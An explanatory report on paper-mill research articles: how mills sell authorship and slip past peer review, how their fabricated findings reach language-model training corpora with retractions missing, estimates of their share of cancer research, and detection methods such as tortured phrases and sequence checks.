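# Paper-mill articles in the training data of language models

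## What are paper mills, and how do their articles reach a language model?

A paper mill is a business that produces research articles, often with invented data, and sells the articles or places on their author lists to people who need publications. These articles appear in scientific journals alongside genuine research and look much like it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text. Developers include millions of scientific articles in those collections to teach the models some science, and some of those articles come from paper mills. A model might therefore learn false findings and repeat them to a doctor, student or chemist who asks about the subject.

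It is hard to establish whether this happens, and how much. Researchers have rarely tested models with paper-mill articles directly. Most tests have used related material: retracted papers, deliberately planted falsehoods, or a stray nonsense phrase.

### What a mill sells, and to whom

COPE (2020), the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors, describes mills as profit-making and possibly illegal outfits that write and sell fraudulent manuscripts that resemble real research. Clients can also buy a place on the author list of an article that a journal has already accepted, or a dataset for their own manuscript. According to Byrne, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations*, mills allegedly handle submission too, sometimes sending one manuscript to several journals at once, and give journals contact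 details for reviewers who do not exist. Some may also answer critics after publication and cite their old products in new ones. These claims remain allegations because mills work in secret, and Byrne, Abalkina and colleagues (2024), in *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills*, still listed how mills operate among the basic open questions.

Prices are easier to study, because many mills advertise. Richardson, Hong and Abalkina (2026), in *BuyTheBy*, collected 18,710 advertisements from seven businesses, on the messaging app Telegram and on the sellers' own websites. The median price was $788 for first place on an article, $676 for second, $570 for third and $420 for fifth. The most expensive place cost $5,631. Nearly two thirds of the advertisements mentioned Scopus, a database of journals that many institutions use to decide which publications count. The researchers chose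 sellers whose advertisements were easy to collect, so the medians are a rough guide to the market at best. *Fake publications in biomedical science* gives a range of $1,000 to $25,000 for a full service, depending on the topic, the journal and whether the client wants fake experiments.

Sellers are easy to find. Journalists at the Estonian broadcaster ERR, posing as an invented computer scientist, messaged seven of them on WhatsApp, and five replied within half an hour, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills offered research paper authorship for up to $800* (2026). Sellers also approach potential clients. Retraction Watch's *A company named Springer that isn’t the publisher is offering authorship* (2026) describes an unsolicited e-mail that the computer scientist Richard Fateman received in August 2026, offering him paid coauthorship. It came from an agency that used the name Springer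 but was not the publisher. The agency's website went offline four days after the article appeared.

The buyers are people whose careers depend on publications that they lack the time, money or training to produce. Byrne and colleagues point to hospital doctors, who may have to meet a publication quota while treating patients full-time. Some institutions also pay cash for each article, which can cover the mill's fee. Byrne and colleagues searched for notices of cancer papers that journals had withdrawn over a mill, an undisclosed third party or a sale. Of the 204 notices they found, 186 concerned authors at hospitals in China. The search covered only one field, so it does not describe all buyers. The seven businesses in *BuyTheBy* mostly served India, Iraq, Central Asia and Eastern Europe.

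Paper-mill clients run only a small risk to their careers. *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, 2026) followed 278 authors from an authorship-for-sale network that came to light in August 2022. More than 90% kept publishing afterwards, and 23% had links to a research grant.

### Getting past the journal

Journals send manuscripts to other researchers for peer review, but Bishop (2026), in *Paper Mills*, explains why this often fails to stop invented studies. Reviewers usually assume that the experiments took place, and some fabrications are convincing. Most of the tens of thousands of human genes have attracted little research, so a mill can take a genuine study, swap in another gene and have a plausible new article, sometimes with the same figures. The mill does this without applying for funding, getting ethics approval or spending months in the laboratory.

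Other mills bypass the reviewers. The pharmacologist Csaba Szabo told Bishop that an organisation in China had offered him money to help place articles, and a mill can also get one of its own people appointed as an editor. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such arrangements at PLOS ONE, a large journal that names the editor of each article. They identified 45 suspicious editors, 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles and 30.2% of those it later retracted. The share of retractions is high partly because the researchers used retractions to help select the editors, but they first tested whether chance could explain each editor's record.

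The same study describes ARDA, a business that guarantees publication in a list of journals. The list grew from 14 titles in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When Scopus dropped a group of journals from its database, ARDA took them off the list and added others.

Paper mills differ from the older ways science goes wrong. A laboratory that mislabels its cells publishes an error without knowing it. A team that tests 100 pollutants and reports only the one that seemed harmful has real data but probably a false conclusion. Fraud can also be the work of one person rather than a business. Wittau and Seifert's *How to fight fake papers* gives the example of Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent study linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Predatory journals publish submissions without quality control. Mills use these journals, but so do honest researchers, and mills also publish in well-regarded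 journals.

Mills do not always write the articles they sell. *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* notes that brokers also sell author places on research that other people carried out in good faith. The author list of such an article is false, but its findings may be sound. If they are, a model trained on the text would learn nothing false about biology from it.

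### Pretraining

A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that really came next more probable, repeating this process trillions of times.

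The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. For example, an article might contain the sentence "Silencing the gene inhibited tumour growth". If the model gave "inhibited" a probability of 0.2 after "Silencing the gene", the penalty is about 1.6. If it gave 0.8, the penalty is about 0.2. Training reduces the penalty by making the model better at predicting what the articles say. The formula doesn't depend on whether anyone silenced a gene, so an invented sentence produces the same kind of adjustment as a true one.

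After pretraining, developers train models further to answer questions and follow instructions. But most of a model's information about an obscure gene or alloy has to come from pretraining text or from documents it retrieves while answering.

### From journal page to training file

In 2018 the *American Journal of Cancer Research* published a paper suggesting that a little-known molecule, SNHG1, might interact with chemical reactions of interest in prostate cancer. Two researchers at Wayne State University in Detroit, Frank Cackowski and Steven Zielske, ran experiments based on the paper and found no link. Zielske then noticed that two graphs, supposedly for different cell lines, were identical. He posted his doubts online in 2020, and the journal withdrew the paper for falsified material or data. GIJN's investigation of paper mills, *Telltale Data Signs of Bogus Scientific Papers and Fraudulent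 Academic Research*, includes this case, but the journal did not mention a mill in its stated reason for the withdrawal. An article like this can reach a model by the following steps.

1. The journal puts the article on its website, as a web page and a PDF.
2. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical research, lists the abstract. This short summary holds the claimed finding and none of the graphs.
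3. If the licence allows, PubMed Central, the library's free archive, stores the full text.
4. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research run by the Allen Institute for AI, adds the abstract and often the full text to its own database, from which developers can draw large datasets.
5. Web crawlers, programs that copy pages automatically, save the journal page and any further copies on other sites. The best-known public collection of such pages is Common Crawl.
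6. A model developer downloads some or all of these sources, converts them to plain text, removes duplicates, cuts the text into tokens and stores the result as a training file.

Converting an article to plain text can remove the evidence against its claims. Two identical graphs exposed the SNHG1 paper, but a text-only training file includes the paper's claim without the graphs.

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of an article. The journal marks its own page, and indexes such as PubMed can add a label. Nobody sends a correction to people who have already downloaded a copy, and a training file has no mechanism for fetching one. Editing the file would not change the weights of a model that has finished training. Retraction notices do not reliably reach even ordinary archives. The Embassy of Good Science's *Paper Mills* repeats a recommendation that publishers look into getting them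 onto all available versions of an article.

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched peS2o, a 2023 dataset of scientific papers, for the titles of 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. About 12,200 of them were there. In a sample of 145, nothing in the dataset mentioned the retraction for 79%. Since all these retractions predate the dataset, timing cannot fully explain the missing notices. Dataset builders who want retraction notices have to collect them separately, and mostly they did not.

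Of the retraction notices for the matched papers, 22% cited a paper mill or manipulated peer review. That would be roughly 2,700 papers, but the category is wider than mills alone and leaves out every mill article that no journal has caught. The study has three weaknesses: an AI model did the readings with almost no human checking, the first control of the matching method failed before a larger check succeeded, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring instrument. The central finding, that thousands of retracted papers appear unmarked in a public training dataset, does not depend on the exact percentages.

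### What the scientific text consists of, and who checks it

Few developers have described their scientific text in as much detail as Meta did in 2022 for Galactica, a model built for science. The model is old now, but its list of sources shows the route above in practice. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) reports a corpus of 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from papers and abstracts. The table compares the corpus's main sources with those of Dolma 3, a much larger and more recent open collection.

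| Corpus | Source | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica (2022) | PubMed Central, full text | 3 million | 23 billion |
| | PubMed abstracts | 21 million | 5 billion |
| | Semantic Scholar, full text | 3 million | 18 billion |
| | Semantic Scholar abstracts | 19 million | 4 billion |
| | arXiv preprints | 2 million | 35 billion |
| Dolma 3 Mix (2025) | Academic PDFs | 83.8 million | 805 billion |
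| | arXiv preprints | 9.1 million | 51 billion |
| | Web pages | 3.15 billion | 4.51 trillion |

To filter for quality, Taylor and colleagues at Meta left out papers from journals with certain keywords or a low impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent articles. This probably removed some junk, but it is a poor way to catch paper-mill articles because clients pay to appear in respectable journals. Of the 204 retracted cancer papers that Byrne and colleagues found, 113 had appeared in two journals with impact factors of 3.4 and 4.4, and six were in a materials chemistry journal with an impact factor of 12.7. A cut-off high enough to exclude these would also exclude a great deal of sound research.

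Dolma 3 is the training text behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. An earlier version, described in *Dolma* (2024), combined web pages with peS2o, a collection of text from academic PDFs. For the new version, the institute replaced peS2o with PDFs from its own crawler, which started from academic sites and paper repositories and stopped at paywalls. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the crawl collected 238 million different PDFs up to December 2024. Removing foreign-language documents, spam and files that would not convert left 160 million. Removing near-duplicates left 156 million, and a search for private personal data reduced that to 148 million. Dropping documents that were largely tables or numbers left 108 million. The final mix used 83.8 million, which supplied 13.6% of its tokens.

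None of these steps uses the journal's reputation, a list of retractions or any sign of fraud, so in that respect the newer corpus has less protection than Galactica had. The web pages went through a quality classifier, a small program that scores text by its resemblance to chosen examples, in this case mostly helpful explanations and chatbot conversations. There is no reason for a fluent fabricated article to score badly. The paywall rule may even help the mills if they publish more often than others in journals that charge authors and are free to read, but *Olmo 3* contains no count that would settle this.

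Much less is public about the commercial models that most people use. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the institute's first open model, observed that developers often withheld pretraining data even when they released the model, and that the documentation often lacked the detail needed to understand the data. Without a list of documents, an outsider cannot count the retracted or suspect papers in a commercial model's training text. The open corpora serve as a stand-in, but it is unknown how closely they resemble the commercial training data.

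### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Scientific text contained many mistakes long before paper mills existed. Whether a few more matter depends on which conclusions they favor.

Suppose a compound has no effect on tumours. Ten honest laboratories test it, and small errors push each result up or down. They report that tumours shrank by these percentages, where a minus sign means growth: 4, −3, 1, −5, 2, −1, 6, −2, −4 and 5. The average is 0.3, close to the true value of zero. More laboratories would bring it closer, since the typical error of an average falls with the square root of the number of results, so four times as many laboratories would halve the error.

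Now a mill sells ten articles on the same compound, all written from one template and all reporting shrinkage of 5%. The average of the twenty articles is 2.65%. Adding more articles of both kinds in equal numbers moves the average toward 2.5%, not toward the true value of zero. In general, if a share f of the articles reports an invented effect b and the true effect is zero, the average approaches f × b as the literature grows. This is systematic bias, which means error that leans in one direction. If the mill had invented its numbers at random, with half reporting shrinkage and half growth, its ten articles would have added mostly noise.

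Pretraining has a comparable property, although a language model does not average effect sizes. The penalty described above is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Five of the ten honest articles report shrinkage, and adding the mill's articles makes it fifteen of twenty. A model with no other evidence would minimise this penalty by giving "shrinks" a probability of about 75% instead of 50%. Real models also learn from sources such as textbooks and related research, so this calculation only illustrates the effect.

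The example does show that what matters is the share of mill articles among papers on a particular topic. Even if mill articles are a small share of all science, they may be a large share of the papers on one little-studied gene. With two genuine papers and eight fabricated ones, f is 0.8 for that gene. The example also assumes that the fabricated articles agree with each other, which is plausible for one mill using one template but less so for several mills working separately.

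Honest laboratories can also distort the average by publishing selectively. Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, notes that the literature already favours positive results because they help researchers' careers. If only the five laboratories that saw shrinkage had published, the average would have been 3.6, which is further from the truth than the average with the mill's articles included.

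## How much of the scientific literature comes from paper mills?

In the example of the ten honest laboratories and the mill, the damage depended on f, the share of mill articles among the papers on a topic. Nobody can look up f for a real topic, so researchers have searched for papers that read like known mill articles, asked publishers how many suspicious manuscripts they receive, matched advertisements to published papers and counted retractions. These methods count different things, and the results range from less than 0.1% of one publisher's conference papers to 46% of the manuscripts submitted to some journals.

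### A classifier for cancer papers

The most detailed estimate is for cancer research and comes from *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a program to recognise the titles and abstracts of paper-mill articles and ran it on 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. A flag means that the text resembles articles that journals have retracted for links to paper mills, but it does not prove fraud.

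The researchers started with the database of Retraction Watch, a non-profit group that records retractions. Its staff had tagged 5,657 of the retracted papers in PubMed as mill products. Of these, 2,270 were about cancer, and 2,202 still had their original abstract rather than a retraction notice. As controls, the researchers chose 2,202 papers they presumed to be genuine. About a third came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, which had no recorded mill retractions, and another third from four prestigious biology journals. Most of the rest were highly cited papers from Taiwan, and the last 5% were by Chinese teams in the same four journals.

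The classifier is a version of BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. BERT reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so the researchers split each title and abstract into sentences. For training, they labeled every sentence from a mill article "paper mill", even the ordinary ones. For a new paper, the model estimates the probability that each sentence came from a mill, and the paper's score is the average. The researchers chose a flagging threshold intended to keep false alarms rare.

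They held back 551 papers for testing. The classifier flagged 239 of the 276 mill articles (87% sensitivity) and did not flag 263 of the 275 controls (96% specificity). A second test used 3,094 suspected mill articles that image specialists had listed online, plus 3,100 new controls. Sensitivity was again 87%, and specificity was 99%.

### Where the flags fall

The classifier flagged about 1% of cancer papers published each year in the early 2000s and more than 15% by the early 2020s. The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022 and fell slightly over the next two years. Scancar and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the fall: publishers may be catching more mill articles, mills may have changed their templates once they had generative AI, and PubMed takes time to list the newest papers. If mills did change their templates, the classifier would be missing some recent mill articles.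 It may also miss old ones, since most of the retracted articles it was trained on appeared between 2013 and 2023.

| Group of papers | Flagged | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancer papers, 1999–2024 | 261,245 | 2,647,471 | 9.9% |
| Gastric cancer | 18,398 | 82,690 | 22% |
| Bone cancer | 8,458 | 39,433 | 21% |
| Liver cancer | 26,730 | 136,719 | 20% |
| First author in China | 177,907 | 497,672 | 36% |
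| First author in Iran | 6,801 | 33,935 | 20% |
| Top tenth of journals by impact factor, 2022 only | 3,383 | 28,991 | 12% |

For most other cancers, the classifier flagged between 10% and 15% of papers, with the lowest shares for breast, skin, prostate and blood cancers. The share varied more by type of research than by type of cancer. The classifier flagged over 10% of papers on cancer biology, treatment and diagnosis, but under 2% of those on epidemiology, health policy or the care of survivors. In a training set of cancer abstracts, suspect text would therefore appear mostly among laboratory findings about genes, molecules and drugs.

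A journal's prestige is only a limited safeguard against paper-mill articles. A July 2026 analysis described on the blog Journal Metrics used the same type of classifier and flagged 4,085 of 33,159 papers (12.3%) in 20 high-impact molecular oncology journals. About 10% of cancer papers at Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley were flagged, more than 108,000 in total. Verduci Editore had the highest rate of any publisher, 67%, and all its cancer papers appeared in one journal.

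### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

The 9.87% includes genuine papers that the classifier flagged by mistake and leaves out mill articles that it missed. Simple algebra can correct for both. Let p be the true share of mill articles. The classifier flags mill articles at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and genuine papers at a rate of 1 − specificity, so:

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

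Solving for p gives:

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the results of the first test, p = (0.0987 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.87 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.0587 / 0.83, or 7.1%. With the second test's specificity of 99%, p is 0.0887 / 0.86, or 10.3%. The difference of three percentage points in specificity alone raises the estimate by about 86,000 papers. The next table keeps sensitivity at 87% and varies the specificity.

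| Specificity | Corrected share | Mill articles among the 2.65 million |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10.3% | 273,000 |
| 98% | 9.3% | 245,000 |
| 96% | 7.1% | 187,000 |
| 95% | 5.9% | 157,000 |
| 93% | 3.6% | 95,000 |
| 91% | 1.1% | 29,000 |

If specificity were about 90.1%, the estimate would fall to zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. Specificity matters so much because most cancer papers are genuine. If about 2.4 million are genuine, each percentage point of specificity lost adds about 24,000 false flags. Sensitivity matters far less. With specificity at 96%, lowering sensitivity from 87% to 80% would raise the estimate only from 7.1% to 7.7%.

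Scancar and colleagues give a narrow 95% confidence interval, 9.83% to 9.90%, for the share of papers flagged, but they calculated none for the classifier's accuracy. The 96% specificity comes from a test in which the classifier misclassified 12 of 275 controls. A standard interval for that result runs from about 92.5% to 97.5%, which puts the corrected share anywhere from 3% to 9%.

The researchers also estimate that if 10% of cancer papers came from mills, around 30% of flagged papers would be false positives. This estimate uses the 96% specificity, but at that specificity the classifier would then have flagged 12.3% of papers, and it actually flagged 9.87%. With the actual figure, about 38% of the flagged papers, some 98,000, would be false positives. At 99% specificity, the number falls to about 24,000. In either case, a flag is weak evidence against any particular paper.

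### Mills or Chinese authors?

All these corrections assume that the classifier makes mistakes on ordinary cancer papers about as often as it did on the controls. That is doubtful, because most of the mill articles it was trained on had Chinese authors and very few of the controls did. The classifier could have learned to recognise how Chinese scientists write English, in which case it would also flag honest papers from the same hospitals.

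Retractions of paper-mill articles are heavily concentrated by country and journal. The blog post *more compelling reasons to distrust chinese research papers* (2022) quotes an earlier study of 1,182 retracted mill articles. In 96.8% of them, almost all the authors were at Chinese institutions, and 15 journals had published 69% of the articles. This may partly reflect where investigators have looked, since articles from an undetected mill serving another country would not be in the sample.

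MicroRNAs and long non-coding RNAs, two kinds of molecule that help regulate genes, were common subjects in the retracted titles. The researchers chose their controls by journal and country, so the classifier may also have learned, in part, to treat papers about microRNA as suspicious. It would then be more likely to flag an honest microRNA paper.

Scancar and colleagues were aware of the risk and included the Taiwanese papers because Taiwan is mainly Mandarin-speaking but had only one recorded mill retraction in cancer research. They also note that the classifier wrongly flagged only 39 of 3,375 controls across both tests. Papers by Chinese authors made up 90% of the mill articles it missed, compared with 47% of all the papers tested. The researchers take this as a sign that the classifier does not over-flag Chinese work.

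Neither argument does much to rule out language bias. The controls contained few Chinese papers, perhaps a dozen in the first test, so the classifier had little opportunity to flag honest Chinese work by mistake. The 90% is also roughly what chance would produce. Mill articles made up half of the papers tested and nearly all the Chinese papers were in that half, so about nine in ten mill articles had Chinese authors, and so would about nine in ten of those missed at random. The Taiwanese controls were a better idea, but they were among the most cited papers from Taiwan and are a poor match for a routine paper by a busy hospital doctor. The researchers accept that some risk of language bias remains and suggest checking a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers by hand.

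Better evidence comes from 873 cancer papers in which other researchers had found wrong gene sequences or unverifiable cell lines. The classifier flagged about 72% of these papers without any information about the errors. That is twice its rate for Chinese cancer papers in general, so nationality alone cannot explain the result. Topic might still explain it, because these errors occur in the same gene studies that mills often imitate.

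The country figures also help to limit how much error any bias could cause. The classifier flagged 3.9% of papers from outside China and 2% of papers from the United States. Even if every American flag was wrong, the false-alarm rate on American papers would be only about 2%. The serious uncertainty is about papers from China, which account for 68% of all flags.

Suppose the classifier has 99% specificity outside China but wrongly flags one in five genuine Chinese papers. With sensitivity still at 87%, the corrected share in China falls from 40% to about 24%, and the share for all cancer research is 7.1%. If every flagged Chinese paper were genuine, the total would be 2.7%. So an estimate of 7% to 10% holds even if the classifier is substantially biased against Chinese authors. Checking a few hundred ordinary Chinese papers would narrow the range more than running the classifier on another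 million abstracts.

### Other ways of counting

In 2023, *Nature* reported an earlier estimate by Adam Day, who runs a company that screens manuscripts for publishers. He also compared papers with known mill articles, but across all of science. Scancar and colleagues cite his result as more than 400,000 suspected articles over 20 years, and about 3% of papers in biology and medicine. A higher rate in cancer research is plausible, because the field has many simple experiments that are easy to fake. But the 261,245 flagged cancer papers would be nearly two thirds of Day's total for all of science, which is hard to believe because mills also sell papers in engineering, computing and education. Either the cancer classifier flags too many papers, Day's method missed many, or both.

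Surveys of publishers give higher figures because they count submissions. In 2022 COPE and STM, a trade association of publishers, found that suspected mill manuscripts made up between 2% and 46% of submissions, depending on the journal. According to Popular Science's *Fake papers are contaminating the world’s scientific literature*, publishers put the figure at about 2% for most journals. The high figures probably come from journals that have already accepted mill articles, since mills return to journals where they have succeeded. Submissions are a poor guide to what a language model is trained on, because journals reject many of these manuscripts and a manuscript sent to five journals counts as five submissions but becomes at most one published paper.

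A survey of potential buyers produced an even higher figure. Among medical residents at large hospitals in southwest China, 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, having someone else write one, or writing one for somebody else. Because the question covered favours for colleagues as well as purchases from mills, the result does not show what share of published articles comes from mills.

*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, by Richardson and colleagues, cites that survey but estimates how fast suspected mill articles are increasing, not what percentage of the literature they make up. Richardson and colleagues combined specialists' lists of suspected mill articles, 32,786 in total, and found that the number doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific publications doubled every 15. At those rates, the number of suspected mill articles would grow a hundredfold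 in ten years, and the number of all publications would grow by a factor of 1.6.

Growth this fast must partly reflect increased detection. The lists include only articles that somebody has noticed, and many more people were looking for mill articles in 2020 than in 2010. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that fraud on this scale may always have existed undetected. The share of papers flagged by the cancer classifier, which applies one standard to every year, rose more slowly, about fifteenfold in roughly two decades. But the classifier has its own bias towards the years covered by its training articles.

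Richardson and colleagues also give evidence that mills, rather than scattered individuals, produced many of these papers. They linked articles in which readers had spotted the same image. The resulting network had 2,213 papers in 20 separate clusters, the largest with 622. Within a cluster, closely linked papers tended to appear in the same years and with the same publishers, as one would expect if a business drew on a stock of images and placed its articles in batches.

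Their comparison of neighbouring fields matters more for f, because it shows differences that an average for all of biology would hide. The fields all study RNA, the molecule that carries and regulates genetic information. Journals published corrections for between 1.5% and 2.5% of papers in each field, which suggests that the fields received about the same amount of scrutiny. But retraction rates differed about fortyfold, from about 0.1% for the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to a peak of around 4% for long non-coding RNAs and for microRNAs in cancer. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) links 1,165 of that field's 2,961 retracted papers, or 39%, to mills.

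### Why retractions undercount

Counting retractions seems safer than relying on a classifier, since a journal has at least examined each paper, but the count depends on how much publishers investigate. In the largest case, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill articles over two years and closed 19 journals after buying Hindawi, an open-access publisher. A publisher that never investigates will retract far fewer papers, however many mill articles it has published.

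Retractions also come late. In the study of 1,182 retracted mill articles, the earliest article dated from 2004 and the first retraction from 2016. Richardson and colleagues could trace 29,956 of their suspected mill articles in a large index of publications, and journals had retracted 8,589 of those (28.7%). Based on current trends, they expect that only about a quarter of suspected mill articles will ever be retracted. The recorded reason for a retraction is also uncertain, because publishers word their notices differently and Retraction Watch's staff have to decide whether a notice describes a mill.

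Paper mills' advertisements can be used to find suspect papers without relying on journals. If a mill advertises a title and a paper with that title later appears, the paper is suspect even if nobody has complained about it. In 2026, *Nature*'s journalists checked part of the *BuyTheBy* collection of advertisements this way. According to Research Information's *Paper mills expose global market for authorship fraud, Nature analysis finds*, they reviewed more than 600 advertisements for around 400 articles and found 53 published papers with matching titles, of which journals had retracted five.

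The count of 53 is probably too low. Richardson and colleagues, who assembled the collection, warn that mills change the wording after advertising a paper and often publish it in a different journal from the one they named. Matching can also flag legitimate papers, because mills copy titles from existing papers. When one Russian business noticed that researchers were watching its site, it added 17,763 fake offers with titles taken from published articles. Including these would have implicated thousands of honest authors, but the researchers could exclude them because each had a price of zero and no working purchase button.

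A larger search covered the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes about 350,000 conference papers a year. *Opening Pandora's box* (Abalkina, Pirelli and colleagues, 2026) collected offers from more than 200 social media channels and matched 2,062 of the advertised titles to papers in 366 sets of IEEE conference proceedings, though a match does not show that the research is false. The overall share is tiny, but at one conference these papers made up 23.51% of the total. The true number of such papers is probably higher, since sellers often delete an advertisement after a few weeks or months, according to *数百条通过广告购买的论文最终刊发* (李, 2026), a report in the newspaper *China Science Daily*.

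In August 2026, IEEE had retracted 66 of the 2,062 papers (3%). By early November it had retracted 1,622 (79%), according to a later report in the same newspaper, *创纪录的撤稿* (王, 2026). That included 1,417 in a single batch, which research-integrity specialists called the largest ever. The count rose only because outsiders had given the publisher a list, so anyone who used retractions to measure the problem in August would have missed almost all of it.

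Journals have not retracted mill articles in cancer research on a comparable scale. The Retraction Watch database contained 2,270 retracted mill articles in the field, while the classifier's corrected total, at 96% specificity, is about 187,000. Even if that total were ten times too high, journals would have retracted only about one mill article in eight. The roughly 2,700 retracted papers estimated from Gracia's figures are therefore probably a small part of the mill articles in that training dataset.

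## How can a paper-mill article be recognised?

Most of the estimates above depend on a person or program noticing that an article looks wrong. Some signs are in the wording, and software can search millions of papers for them. Others are in the experimental details, such as a DNA sequence that does not match the gene, a cell line that no supplier sells, or a photograph that has already appeared in a paper about something else. Few of these signs prove fraud by themselves, and several disappear when a developer converts the article into training text.

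### Tortured phrases

Journals use plagiarism checkers, which compare a manuscript with published text and report matching passages. To get around them, some authors run copied text through software that replaces words with synonyms. The software works word by word, even within technical terms, so "random forest", the name of a statistical method, may become "irregular timberland".

Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov gave these substitutes their name in *Tortured phrases* (2021). They found the first examples by chance and used them to find others. They also found websites that produce this kind of gibberish for free.

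| Tortured phrase | Standard term |
|---|---|
| counterfeit consciousness | artificial intelligence |
| profound neural organization | deep neural network |
| flag to clamor | signal to noise |
| subterranean insect province | ant colony |
| bosom peril | breast cancer |
| glucose bigotry | glucose intolerance |

*From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) points out that tortured phrases do not come from poor English. A chemist writing in a second language may get the grammar wrong, but will have read "signal to noise" hundreds of times. A tortured phrase shows that somebody used software to disguise a text, but that could have been a lone plagiarist using the same websites as a mill, and the copied text may describe a genuine experiment.

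### Searching 130 million papers

Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov also built the Problematic Paper Screener, a website that lists published articles with signs like these. It searches about 130 million papers in Dimensions, a commercial database, every week, according to The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025). Each search looks for a known phrase, often with extra conditions. For example, "bosom" counts only if the article also contains "breast". A search can require several words to appear within five words of each other, which catches small variations, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

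The website lists an article if it matches at least five phrases, or one that is unmistakable, such as "sign to clamor". Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* puts the listed articles at 3% of all articles with at least one match. Many of the other matches must be innocent. "Surface region", for example, is on the list as a garbled form of "surface area", but it is also an ordinary phrase. Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* gives 38,686 papers that contain both phrases. Volunteers read the listed articles and report problems on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers.

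An early version of the screener had 276 phrases and had found 1,694 papers, according to *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (2022). By January 2024 it had about 4,000 phrases and more than 12,000 articles (*Year after year*, 2024), and by February 2025 it had 6,545 phrases and 18,582 articles (*Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences*, 2025). The number of articles per phrase fell from about six to three, as one would expect if the searchers found the most common phrases first. The growth therefore reflects the searchers' work as well as any change in what mills produce.

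The 18,582 articles are only about one in 7,000 of those in the database, and less than 5% of the 400,000 that Adam Day suspected of coming from paper mills. Most mill articles probably contain no tortured phrases.

The screener also misses phrases that nobody has added to its list. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found tortured phrases in 2 of a sample of 101 papers, while the screener found only nine more in a wider set of 7,375. At the sample's rate of 2%, the wider set would contain about 150 such papers. But two cases are too few for a firm estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 7%, or from about 15 papers to more than 500, so the screener may have caught most of them or hardly any.

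The screener also raises false alarms. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues compared it with a second search program on Hindawi articles. Of the first 200 results they checked, 48 were false alarms, caused by faulty indexing or badly designed searches. These 200 were not a random sample, so the screener's overall error rate may be different, but the result shows why somebody has to read each article.

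Tortured phrases in published papers also suggest that the journal or conference did not review them carefully. *Year after year* identified 172 conference series that had published two or more articles with tortured phrases, spread over at least two editions. One series had published 82 over six years. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reports that IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, retracted nearly 100 conference papers, one of which discussed "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" instead of smart grids and smart homes.

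### Templates, reagents and cell lines

A mill that reuses a study can swap the disease as well as the gene. A typical title has the form "Gene A promotes the growth of cancer B by regulating molecule C", and the text has similar slots for these names. With 50 genes, 10 cancers and 20 molecules, one template yields 10,000 titles. The wording around the slots stays much the same, which is probably part of what the cancer classifier in the previous section learned to recognise. But honest laboratories also use formulaic titles for routine experiments, so such a title is weak evidence that a paper came from a mill.

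Errors in filling the slots are more informative. Researchers silence a gene with a short piece of RNA that matches its sequence, and measure its activity with short pieces of DNA called primers. Both are typically about 20 letters long, and each letter is one of four, so there are 4²⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. The human genome has about 3 billion letters on each of its two strands, so a random 20-letter sequence has less than a 1% chance of appearing anywhere in it. A sequence that does appear usually identifies its target.

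Jennifer Byrne and Cyril Labbé used this fact in a program called Seek & Blastn. It works as follows:

1. The program extracts the sequences from a paper, along with the gene that the authors name for each one.
2. It looks up each sequence with BLASTN, a standard tool for searching public databases of genetic sequences.
3. It reports any disagreement between the stated target and the real one.
4. A person checks the result.

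An experiment cannot have worked as described if a sequence that should silence gene A really matches gene B, or if a control sequence that should match no human gene does match one. Honest authors sometimes mistype sequences or copy them from a faulty paper, so a single wrong sequence may be a mistake. Several such errors in one paper, or the same wrong sequence in papers from unconnected teams, are harder to explain.

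Readers can check cell lines in a similar way. A cell line is a stock of cells that laboratories keep growing and share, and public catalogues record where each line came from. Some papers name lines that appear in no catalogue and that no supplier sells. This differs from ordinary mislabelling, where the cells exist but are not what the label says. The screener's list of suspect phrases includes "aneurysm cells", with a note that no such line exists. The phrase matches 579 papers, though some of these may describe cells from a patient's aneurysm.

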